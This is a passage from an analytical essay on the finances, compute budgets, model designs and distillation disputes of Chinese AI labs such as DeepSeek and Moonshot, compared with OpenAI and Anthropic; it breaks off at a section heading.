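DeepSeek then sought another 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of 500 billion yuan ($74 billion) before the new money, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round at $74 Billion Valuation* (2026). It raised about twice that, $15 billion, according to an October 22 Wall Street Journal report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). If that valuation didn't change, the new investors own about 17% of the company.

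The two rounds total $22.4 billion, including Liang's own money. That is well over half of the $38 billion that Yap's "barely a tenth" implies for all Chinese AI startups since 2023. News of the second round came two weeks after his column.

DeepSeek's spending has risen just as fast. 黄 cites figures from The Information:

- Spending on AI infrastructure, which includes rented servers as well as chips, was about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) from January to July 2026, compared with 1.2 billion yuan in all of 2025.
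- Revenue in those seven months was about 475 million yuan ($70 million), roughly ten times the total for 2025.
- The net loss was about 715 million yuan ($106 million).

The loss is small compared with the infrastructure bill, presumably because DeepSeek spreads the cost of its chips over several years. At that rate of infrastructure spending, $22.4 billion would last eight years, but the money will run out much sooner because DeepSeek also plans to add about a gigawatt of computing capacity, equal to about 3% of China's data center capacity at the end of 2025.

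In September, DeepSeek hired the investment bank CITIC Securities to prepare an initial public offering (IPO) on the STAR Market, Shanghai's exchange for technology companies, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). The listing could come early in 2027.

### Moonshot

Moonshot's valuation rose fivefold in nine months. It raised $700 million in January at a $10 billion valuation, then over $2 billion more in May from investors including the delivery company Meituan, the state-owned phone operator China Mobile and the private equity firm CPE. Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, puts its valuation at $31.5 billion in a summer round and about $50 billion in the latest one. Earlier backers include Alibaba, Tencent, IDG Capital and HSG, formerly Sequoia Capital China.

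Moonshot raised $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to KPMG's lists. Its total fundraising is higher, because that figure excludes later rounds and everything raised before 2026.

Moonshot filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in September and hoped to raise $3 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). By October the reported target was up to $5 billion, with the listing expected in the first quarter of 2027. Kitson warns that the listing could be delayed because Chinese agencies have reportedly opened data security investigations involving Moonshot and DeepSeek.

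Moonshot's filing is confidential, so its losses are unknown. Its revenue is known only as annual recurring revenue (ARR), a recent month's subscription and usage income multiplied by twelve. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts ARR at $300 million in June. An estimate from September is $1 billion, so ARR may have more than tripled around the release of Kimi K3.

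### Z.ai and MiniMax

Z.ai and MiniMax publish accounts because they are publicly listed. *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (Gordon, 2026) summarizes their 2025 results. Z.ai's revenue rose 132% to 724 million yuan ($104.8 million), and the company lost 4.7 billion yuan ($680 million). MiniMax's revenue rose 159% to $79 million, 70% of it from outside China, and its adjusted net loss was $250 million.

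If a company's costs are roughly its revenue plus its loss, customers paid for about 13% of Z.ai's costs and 24% of MiniMax's. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because an adjusted loss leaves out some items.

The listings raised little by the standards of the industry. Six Chinese AI and chip companies, including these two, raised a total of $3.6 billion in Hong Kong that month (The Wire China, 2026), a quarter of the size of DeepSeek's second private round.

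However, a listed company can sell more shares later, and may raise more than it did in the first sale. Z.ai's market value had reached $66 billion by September. At that price, it could raise $3.3 billion by issuing 5% more shares, almost as much as the six January listings raised together. But the price could fall before it sells them, and both stocks have moved by more than 10% in a single day.

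### The four beside OpenAI and Anthropic

The American valuations below are May figures from Caixin's *China’s Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026). The revenue column gives Rhodium Group's estimates of ARR from September.

| Company | Raised in 2026 | Valuation | Listing | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $22.4 billion, almost $3 billion of it from the founder | $74 billion before the second round | Shanghai, planned for 2027 | $0.5 billion |
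| Moonshot | At least $2.7 billion | About $50 billion | Hong Kong, planned for early 2027 | $1 billion |
| Z.ai | Part of the $3.6 billion from six listings | $66 billion | Hong Kong, January 2026 | $1.8 billion |
| MiniMax | Part of the same $3.6 billion | Briefly above Baidu's, by April | Hong Kong, January 2026 | $0.8 billion |
| OpenAI | $122 billion in the first quarter | $852 billion | Planned | $40 billion |
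| Anthropic | $95 billion in the first half | $900 billion | Reported in mid-November as imminent | $65 billion |

DeepSeek has raised about a quarter as much in 2026 as Anthropic raised in just the first six months of the year. The revenue gap is much wider, with Anthropic earning 130 times as much as DeepSeek.

### Why Chinese startups list early

Chinese startups list while they still have very little revenue. Z.ai's revenue was about $105 million in the year before its listing. Anthropic's ARR was already about 600 times that when *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company might go public within a week.

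China has less private money than the US for large, late funding rounds. Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round in February, nearly three times what all Chinese AI companies together had been raising in a year. Chinese fund managers were seeking about 2.5 times as much money as their investors had available, according to Caixin, and the ten largest managers took in about 80% of all the money raised in 2025.

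US and Chinese government rules keep out much of the foreign money that could fill the gap. Since January 2025, the United States has banned its investors from backing Chinese AI and chip companies. In April 2026, China's economic planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without its approval. Lazarus says that Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders, prompted the order, and that the order has much the same effect as a ban.

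A Hong Kong listing lets companies raise money from international investors again, while a mainland listing mostly reaches Chinese investors, including the many individuals who trade shares there. According to Gordon, companies that Beijing regards as national champions tend to list on the mainland first, and internet companies tend to list in Hong Kong. DeepSeek fits this pattern well, since foreign investors were not among the candidates for its first funding round.

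Chinese startups such as Moonshot and DeepSeek may also want to list soon, before valuations fall. In May, investors valued Z.ai and MiniMax at more than 100 times their ARR, compared with 20 to 30 times for Anthropic. Caixin attributes the high valuations partly to the fact that hardly any other companies of this kind were listed anywhere in the world. It also expects that investors may go back to judging AI companies by their earnings once Anthropic lists. That would hurt companies with large losses.

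AI Frontiers sees the early listings as part of a wider difference in strategy. American startups raise huge sums to give themselves time to develop more advanced models, while Chinese startups, with less money and computing power, must find commercial uses sooner.

### Rhodium's revenue estimates

The American research firm Rhodium Group estimated in September that OpenAI and Anthropic together had ten times the ARR of the main Chinese developers. It put OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion combined, ByteDance at about $4 billion, Alibaba at $2.4 billion, and the four startups at $4.1 billion combined. CNBC reported the estimates, and China Money Network summarizes them.

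The Chinese revenue total of $10.5 billion is exactly a tenth of the American total. But Yap writes about startups, and the four Chinese startups had only 4% as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic, which puts them further behind than his "barely a tenth" suggests.

The estimate for DeepSeek is doubtful. An ARR of $500 million means about $42 million a month, but The Information's figures give an average of $10 million a month up to July. Both can be right only if revenue rose very steeply over the summer. If monthly revenue was still close to that average, DeepSeek's ARR was nearer $120 million, and its valuation was over 600 times ARR instead of the 163 times Rhodium calculated.

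ARR also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's rose from over $40 billion in May to $65 billion in September. Z.ai told investors that its ARR was $1.8 billion, which is 17 times its revenue for all of 2025. Neither company's ARR shows how much it will earn over the next year, because customers who pay by use can leave at any time.

Kai-Fu Lee, an AI entrepreneur who once ran Google in China, expects the labs to make money. He told Fortune that people had also doubted the business models of ByteDance, Meituan and the shopping company Pinduoduo before they became some of China's biggest companies. The comparison is fair for demand, but an AI model costs more to run with every extra user, and customers can switch to a rival's model fairly easily.

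### How heavy use brings in little money

Price is the simplest explanation. Fortune reported in July that even large American companies were quietly adopting Chinese models to control their AI bills. According to BCG's price data from May, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 cost about 15% as much per token as GPT-5.5. If customers used the same number of tokens from each, Moonshot would receive about 13% of the combined revenue.

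Kimi is open-weight, so other companies can sell access to it without paying Moonshot, unless the license requires payment. Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a share of what they earn from hosting Kimi. A deal would bring in money without Moonshot having to find the chips to serve those customers.

A lot of use is also free. ByteDance's Doubao is China's most popular AI app, and the Doubao model processed more than 120 trillion tokens a day in March. At that rate, ByteDance's ARR of about $4 billion works out to roughly 9 cents per million tokens. The real figure is probably lower, because use has presumably grown since March.

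Developers could try charging more, as DeepSeek decided to do in the summer for access to its models. But 黄 points out that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that Alibaba and Tencent also made some models cheaper. DeepSeek's own increase and its competitors' cuts were both shrinking its price advantage.

### What "more than half of token traffic" counts

The figure in Yap's column is probably a share of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers. Shares there change much faster than shares of the world market would. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) gives two examples. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025 and had nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens within a year. Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 and was in the top three by the end of the month. Developers on a marketplace can switch models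 in minutes, so a cheap new release can win a large share before most companies have tested it.

OpenRouter's data exclude Doubao users and direct customers of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the true Chinese share could be higher or lower.

China's share of the world's tokens could be more than half. China's data regulator counted 140 trillion tokens a day in March, and BCG projected that China would process most of the world's tokens in the second quarter. Rhodium's revenue estimates don't rule this out. If each country's models handled half of the tokens, American developers would have to earn about ten times as much per token as Chinese developers, which is close to the gap in list prices. Free use of Chinese models could account for the remaining difference.

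But most of those Chinese tokens probably come from ByteDance. If it counts tokens the same way the regulator does, its Doubao handled about six-sevenths of the country's total in March. A world share based on these counts would mainly reflect how popular ByteDance's apps are inside China, and ByteDance isn't one of the startups whose funding worries Yap.

### How scarce money was in 2026

The best-known Chinese startups had more funding offers than they could accept in 2026, although Yap says that outside funding is scarce. An investor at a Hong Kong family office told the Financial Times about recent offers of DeepSeek shares through eight channels. Demand is strong enough that some middlemen charge 6% to more than 15% upfront for indirect stakes in the company, and some want up to 40% of any profits above an agreed level.

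The boom reached other companies too. In May, StepFun was expected to raise nearly $2.5 billion. The memory chip maker CXMT raised $8 billion from its Shanghai IPO in July, more than twice the total from the six January listings in Hong Kong. Yap himself notes that newly registered venture funds raised more money in the first five months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

This is hard to reconcile with his main claim that a lack of money is the biggest threat to the next wave of Chinese AI. Moonshot, which made his main example, Kimi K3, rose in valuation from $10 billion to about $50 billion in the same year. DeepSeek wanted $7.4 billion and got $15 billion.

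Yap's description is more accurate for a founder without a famous model. The ten largest fund managers can't back everyone, and state funds prefer more established companies. The median Chinese AI round was $7.4 million in 2026, up from $4 million in 2020, according to PitchBook figures that Lazarus cites. The 2026 median would have covered about a day of DeepSeek's infrastructure spending.

### What the remedies would cost

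Yap recommends IPOs, private credit and borrowing against shares, the last of which is his employer's business.

An IPO is the cheapest of these funding sources for a startup that investors already want. If Moonshot raises $3 billion at a $50 billion valuation, its existing owners give up about 6% of the company. In January they gave up about 7% for $700 million.

The share price isn't the only drawback of listing in Hong Kong. Moonshot first had to dismantle the overseas holding company through which investors owned it, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. Chinese regulators treat a Hong Kong listing as an overseas one and must approve it, and a company working on strategic technology may have difficulty getting that approval. After listing, the company has to publish its losses and answer to shareholders who may disagree with the founder's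 plans. Few startups can attract public investors before they make money, so listing mostly helps companies that could also raise money privately.

Private credit lets the founder keep the whole company, but the company must pay interest whether or not its models succeed. At an interest rate of 10%, a $1 billion loan would cost $100 million a year. That would have taken nearly all of Z.ai's 2025 revenue but would take less than 6% of its September ARR, so Z.ai may now be able to borrow sensible amounts. Lenders don't share in the profits if a model becomes a hit, so they want steady income or equipment they can seize, and a young lab that rents its servers has neither.

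Borrowing against shares is cheaper, at 3 to 4% interest on the terms EquitiesFirst once described. But the loan is 60 or 70% of the shares' value, so if the price falls by half, the shares are worth less than the debt. The contract determines what happens then. Such a fall is a serious risk with stocks that can move by more than 10% in a day.

The loan also goes to the shareholder, who must then put the money into the company. To pay for DeepSeek's infrastructure from January to July 2026, a founder would have had to pledge between $2.3 billion and $2.7 billion of listed shares. Only the founders of the most successful listed companies have that much, and those companies can issue new shares instead.

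Revenue sharing, Yap's other suggestion, would raise very little for a lab like DeepSeek. A tenth of DeepSeek's revenue in those seven months was $7 million, so no investor would have advanced more than a tiny fraction of the $1.6 billion it spent. Revenue sharing suits a small company that builds applications on someone else's model, because such a company has customers and doesn't need to buy thousands of chips.

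## How a lab with less compute stays close

DeepSeek spent about $1.6 billion on infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, nearly 300 times the $5.6 million figure that made it famous. The smaller figure comes from its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, the December 2024 model on which it built its reasoning model R1, and covers only chip rental for the final training run.

### What a model costs

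The final training run produces the weights a company releases. Before that, researchers test ideas in smaller runs, generate training data, and start runs that fail or produce models the public never sees. The company also pays its staff. DeepSeek stated in its report that its $5.6 million training figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but commentators still compared it with the entire budgets of American labs.

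The figure is believable as the price of a final run. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate such prices in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* by dividing the number of operations in a run by the number one chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly rent. They assume that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak speed in ordinary training and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, including the V3 run. That would cost about $9 million at 25% of peak speed and $2 an hour, or $4.8 million at 35% and $1.50.

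Denain and Wu also compared what three companies spent on final training runs with the rest of their spending on compute for research and development. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
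| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |

If DeepSeek's final run made up a similar share of its research compute, that compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million in total, not including salaries. Moonshot has roughly 300 employees, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Paying that many people what DeepSeek pays its junior researchers would cost $30 million to $60 million a year, so a Chinese lab can easily spend more on staff than on a final run.

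### How much compute single models took

Epoch AI estimates training compute for models whose developers publish enough detail, and guesses for some others. The guesses are marked as speculative here.

| Model | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 33 | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142.2 |
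| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500, speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66, speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

By Epoch AI's numbers, GPT-5 took 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. But compute and ability are only loosely related. Grok 4 took 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 but scores slightly lower. Three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, the updated R1 matched it with an eighth of the compute.

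Kimi K3's training compute can be roughly estimated from its size. Training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter, which is a weight the model uses to process that token. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on the earlier model, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, or about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to Moonshot's model card. Training it would have taken about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations with the same number of tokens, or 1.9 × 10²⁵ with 30 trillion. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 implies about 30 trillion tokens, if that model is the same size as Kimi K2. Neither figure for Kimi K3 includes the later stage in which the model learns by trial and error.

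Kimi K3 probably took two or three times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, but well under half the compute guessed for GPT-5, which came out almost a year earlier. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% of peak speed, its final training run would have cost between $20 million and $45 million. Moonshot, its developer, raised $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026.

### What lag to expect from a tenth of the compute

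The following calculation is the author's own, and it is deliberately simple. Suppose a leading lab reaches some level of ability with all the compute it can put into one model. Better methods and data then reduce the compute needed for that level by a factor g every year. A follower with 1/k of the leader's compute has to wait until the requirement has fallen by a factor of k. After t years it has fallen by g^t, so the follower arrives when g^t = k. In months,

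lag = 12 × ln k / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, k is 10.

| Yearly factor g | Expected lag |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 30 months |
| 3 | 25 months |
| 10 | 12 months |
| 50 | 7 months |
| 250 | 5 months |

For a five-month lag, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would have to fall 250-fold every year. Moonshot puts the improvement from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, released a year apart, at about 2.5-fold. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that this measures how much the model improves for a given amount of compute. By Epoch AI's figures, the updated R1 took a fifth of GPT-4's compute 26 months later, which implies that the compute needed fell about twofold a year. The true rate must be higher, since R1 is also a much better model.

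The follower catches up by using more compute as well as better methods. If its compute triples in a year while the compute required falls threefold, g is 3 × 3 = 9. By the estimates above, Moonshot's training compute rose 3.3-fold to 6.3-fold from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3. Multiplying by the 2.5-fold gain in efficiency gives a g of 8 to 16 and an expected lag of 10 to 13 months. Kimi K3's actual lag on the preliminary ECI was four to five months, roughly half the expected lag or less.

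The formula also implies that the lag stays constant as long as k and g do. Epoch AI explains the fairly steady gap between Chinese and American models the same way, guessing that the overall difference in compute hasn't changed much.

Part of the mismatch may come from k. A tenfold ratio between two companies' budgets covers everything they do with their chips, but a model's ability depends mostly on the compute that goes into that model. With a g of 10, a follower with 38% of the leader's compute should lag by five months. A Chinese lab could get closer to that share by concentrating on one model, while an American lab divides its chips among experiments, several models and far more customers. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so the national figures understate how much compute some have.

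The measured lag may also be shorter than the real one, because American labs hold back finished models and some developers train for public tests. Luck is another possible explanation. scaling01 points out that looking only at the fastest-improving Chinese labs selects the ones whose risky bets paid off.

Moonshot also makes up for some of its shortage of training compute by using more compute when the model answers. Kimi K3 writes a lot of tokens before it answers, and Moonshot ran its published tests with the model set to maximum effort. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, a competitor, called it "very token hungry". The cost data support this. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis measured an average cost of $0.94 per task for Kimi K3, only slightly less than the $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A lab that is short of training compute can raise its scores this way, but it or its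 customers then pay for the extra tokens in every answer.

### Inventing better methods

Epoch AI's April 2026 essay examines three ways a lab could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute: inventing better methods, copying other labs' methods, and using other labs' models. According to the essay, each closes the gap only if it helps the smaller lab more than the larger one. If both adopt the same method, the tenfold difference in compute remains.

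The savings themselves are real. The easiest to calculate comes from a design called a mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of the model for each token. It works like this in 92 of Kimi K3's 93 layers:

1. The layer contains 896 small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them.
2. When a token arrives, the router scores how well each expert suits it.
3. The 16 experts with the highest scores process the token. Two shared experts process every token, and the other 880 do nothing.
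4. The layer combines the results and passes them to the next layer.

Kimi K3 uses under 4% of its 2.8 trillion parameters for any one token, and Kimi K2 used 32 billion of its one trillion. If Kimi K2 had used all its parameters for every token, training would have taken 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the guess for GPT-5, instead of 3.0 × 10²⁴.

This overstates the benefit, because a model that uses 3% of its parameters at a time is weaker than one of the same size that uses them all. A commenter on thezvi's essay *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* guesses that activating a thirtieth of the parameters is worth about six times as much compute, not thirty. Moonshot's own experiments found that adding experts at a fixed amount of compute consistently made the model better at predicting text it hadn't seen, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025). Moonshot therefore used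 384 experts in Kimi K2, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3, and still activated only eight per token.

The design still requires a lot of memory, because the idle experts must stay loaded in case the next token is routed to them. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, too much for one of Nvidia's eight-chip DGX B200 servers, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked chips. Some experts may also get far more tokens than others, leaving some chips idle while the rest finish. Moonshot now adjusts the router using the statistical distribution of its scores, a method that *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes as a faster-reacting version of DeepSeek's.

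Kimi K3 also saves compute on attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Standard attention compares every token with every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. In 69 of its 93 layers, Kimi K3 instead keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each new token, so doubling the length only doubles the work. The summary loses detail, so the other 24 layers still make the full comparison. On very long texts, this design removes about three-quarters of the comparisons. It saves little on short texts, where attention is a small part of the work.

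Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, believes that scarcity led Chinese labs to such methods while American labs simply used more compute. He estimates that the new algorithms reduce the complexity of attention tenfold (quoted in Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). Epoch AI partly agrees. A smaller lab has more reason to look for savings, and it loses less if a risky training run fails.

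But Epoch AI thinks larger labs probably still have the advantage in research. They can run more experiments, which take up most of a lab's research compute, and they pay better. Some inventions, such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, also help more at larger scale. Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, developed the Transformer-based language model, the scaling laws that predict how performance grows with compute, and the reasoning model, though Epoch AI concedes that none of these necessarily took much compute to invent.

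Moonshot's Kimi K3 is some evidence that a smaller lab can stay close with less compute. Days before its release, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Kimi K3 came close to the frontier without reaching it, and SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, afterwards credited a small and very talented team with making up for much of the compute deficit. Moonshot also saved compute by having an early version of Kimi K3 do most of the team's work on speeding up the model's kernels late in development.

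### Copying what others have found

A lab that knows which ideas work can skip the experiments needed to find them. OpenAI's final training runs used about a tenth of its research compute in 2024, so a lab that copied it perfectly could in principle have produced the same models for a tenth of the money, which would cancel a tenfold disadvantage.

No real lab comes close to this. If copying replaced most experiments, followers would spend a much larger share of their compute on final runs than the leader does. MiniMax spends a larger share than OpenAI, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to 12.2% without its video models, though Denain and Wu call that figure a lower bound. They also consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion from. Even if MiniMax's higher share is taken at face value, OpenAI still has 15 times as much compute for final runs, compared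 with 35 times as much for research.

Copying can still be fast. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a rival within seven months from little more than a rough description of the design. Epoch AI estimates that the rival used half as much compute, but it scored 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. One of them, R1, may have used a tenth of o1's compute, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

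Knowing that something is possible lets a lab work on it with some confidence. But the follower still needs time to find out what works and then train a new model. If training alone takes three months, the leader has had three more months to advance. This delay would remain even if the leader published everything on the day of release.

Chinese labs learn a lot from one another. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses a compressed form of attention that DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model, and K3's way of balancing experts builds on DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot has also published its own attention method and the software to run it. A Chinese lab therefore benefits from more research than its own budget pays for.

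American companies can read the same publications and download the same models as Chinese labs. Thinking Machines, an American lab, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). The most advanced American labs publish much less about their own methods, so open publication may help them more than it helps Chinese labs. Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold gap.

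### Training on another model's answers

Distillation, the third method, means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the strict sense, the weaker model learns from the probability the stronger one assigns to every possible next token. Outside customers usually see only the finished text, so the current dispute is about a simpler version, in which a lab collects a strong model's answers to many questions, discards the bad ones, and trains the weaker model to produce similar answers.

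Training on a stronger model's solutions saves compute because a worked solution contains much more information than a grade. A model learning by trial and error may need many attempts to solve a hard problem once, and then learns little more than that the attempt succeeded. It can learn from every step of a worked solution.

In the clearest experiment, DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. The training set had about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens, roughly 1/4,000 of the text used to train Kimi K2.

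| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. On MATH, a model with a fifth of R1's active parameters did almost as well as R1. Epoch AI estimates that distillation saved several orders of magnitude of initial training compute there, but only several-fold on GPQA, which depends more on knowledge. The smallest model did badly on both AIME and GPQA. (Four answer choices make 25% the score for pure guessing on GPQA.)

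We can't infer much about general ability from savings on one test, and the broader evidence is weaker. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. GPT-5 mini may be another example. It probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people preferred GPT-5 only 56% of the time. But GPT-5 mini's ECI is more than 4 points lower, which suggests that the preference votes don't reflect the full difference.

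Epoch AI concludes that distillation could let a lab close to the frontier use several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It considers this the most convincing of the three explanations because distillation helps the follower much more than the leader.

A saving of that size would be enough to explain the lag. If distillation lets a follower use a quarter of the compute it would otherwise need, a tenfold disadvantage becomes a 2.5-fold one. With Moonshot's g of 8 to 16, the formula then gives a lag of four to five months, which almost exactly matches the measured lag for Kimi K3. The match is weak evidence, because the factor of four is an assumption, and unreleased American models or training for public tests could account for the same difference.

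Distillation also has limits that the formula leaves out. The stronger model has to exist first, so a lab that relied on distillation alone would always be behind. American companies can also choose not to release their best models. And copied answers don't teach a model everything it needs to act on its own over many steps. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argues that this takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and learns from the results. Moonshot appears to have done a lot of it. The company created 51.2 million sandboxes, temporary virtual computers in which a model can work, to train and test Kimi K3.

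A model that learns from a stronger one may also inherit its gaps. One hypothesis in thezvi's essay is that Kimi K3 was weak at hacking because it learned from Claude Fable 5, which refuses such tasks. If so, Z.ai must have found another way to teach GLM-5.3, which did much better at hacking a few weeks later.

### The accusations

American companies made their main accusations in February 2026. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

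On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew.

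China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to its own scientific and technological strength. Moonshot's technical report describes a different kind of distillation, in which the company trained nine specialized models of its own and distilled their abilities into Kimi K3.

Whether Chinese labs trained on American models' answers matters less for Yap's argument than how much they gained from it. According to the advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Epoch AI's evidence supports the weaker claim that distillation is a large supplement.

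If distillation were the core of China's success, one would expect MiniMax, which did the most of it, to have better models. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, leaving about 3 million for DeepSeek and Moonshot together, yet scaling01 doesn't include it among China's frontier labs. The data could still be useful. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Lambert suggests, 10 million exchanges would give MiniMax about 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used to distill R1. Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

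It is hard to tell from a model's output whether it was trained on another model's. GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, and an analysis of the words and phrases models tend to use suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on output from OpenAI's models to training on output from Google's. But the web now contains so much AI-written text that one model can come to resemble another without any deliberate copying. Some people have also claimed that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

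The agencies also claimed that distillation allowed DeepSeek to understate its $5.6 million training cost. If DeepSeek did distill American models to train V3, the figure leaves out what those models cost to develop. It could still be accurate for the cost of chip time in the final training run, which is all DeepSeek claimed in its report.

Several outside experts doubt that distillation alone explains Kimi K3's results. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that they "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". Anastasios Angelopoulos, chief executive of Arena, told The Information that the model challenges the idea that Chinese developers advance simply by learning from American ones. thezvi, who is generally skeptical of claims that China has caught up, thinks distillation from Claude clearly helped but is nowhere near the full explanation.

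He suspects that much of it came from Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which limits how much it could have contributed. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training, but it must have chosen K3's design and done most of the initial training before Fable 5's release. Older versions of Claude were available throughout.

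## Whether money or chips hold Chinese labs back more

Yap concludes that money, not technology, is the biggest threat to China's next AI startups. A Chinese lab is short of money if having ten times as much tomorrow would get it about ten times the compute, and short of chips if it would get hardly any more.

When the column appeared in October 2026, a rich Chinese lab could still pay for more compute, partly by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Six weeks later, a US rule blocked much of that renting. Chips now probably hold back the leading labs more than money does, though money is still the tighter limit for a young startup without a famous model.

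### What ten times the money would buy

DeepSeek's infrastructure spending rose from an average of 100 million yuan a month in 2025 to almost 1.6 billion a month from January to July 2026. Some of the extra money went on higher prices, so its compute presumably grew less than its spending. But DeepSeek clearly found a lot of compute to buy, which is the best evidence that money was the main limit at the time.

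Repeating that increase would be much harder. Ten times DeepSeek's 2026 rate would be about $27 billion a year, a fifth of the capital expenditure expected from China's four biggest spenders. Every source of that much compute has a limit besides price:

| Source of compute | What limits a lab that has the money |
|---|---|
| Nvidia chips imported into China | US licenses and the Chinese government's permission |
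| Nvidia chips rented abroad | A US license requirement for all but small amounts |
| Chinese chips | Total output, which every other Chinese company also wants |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | US enforcement, which has become stricter |

A single lab could still get more Chinese chips by outbidding ByteDance or Alibaba. But if every lab had ten times the money, they would mostly bid up the price of the same chips. The test can therefore have different results for one company and for the industry, and Yap is writing about a whole generation of startups.

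### The case for money

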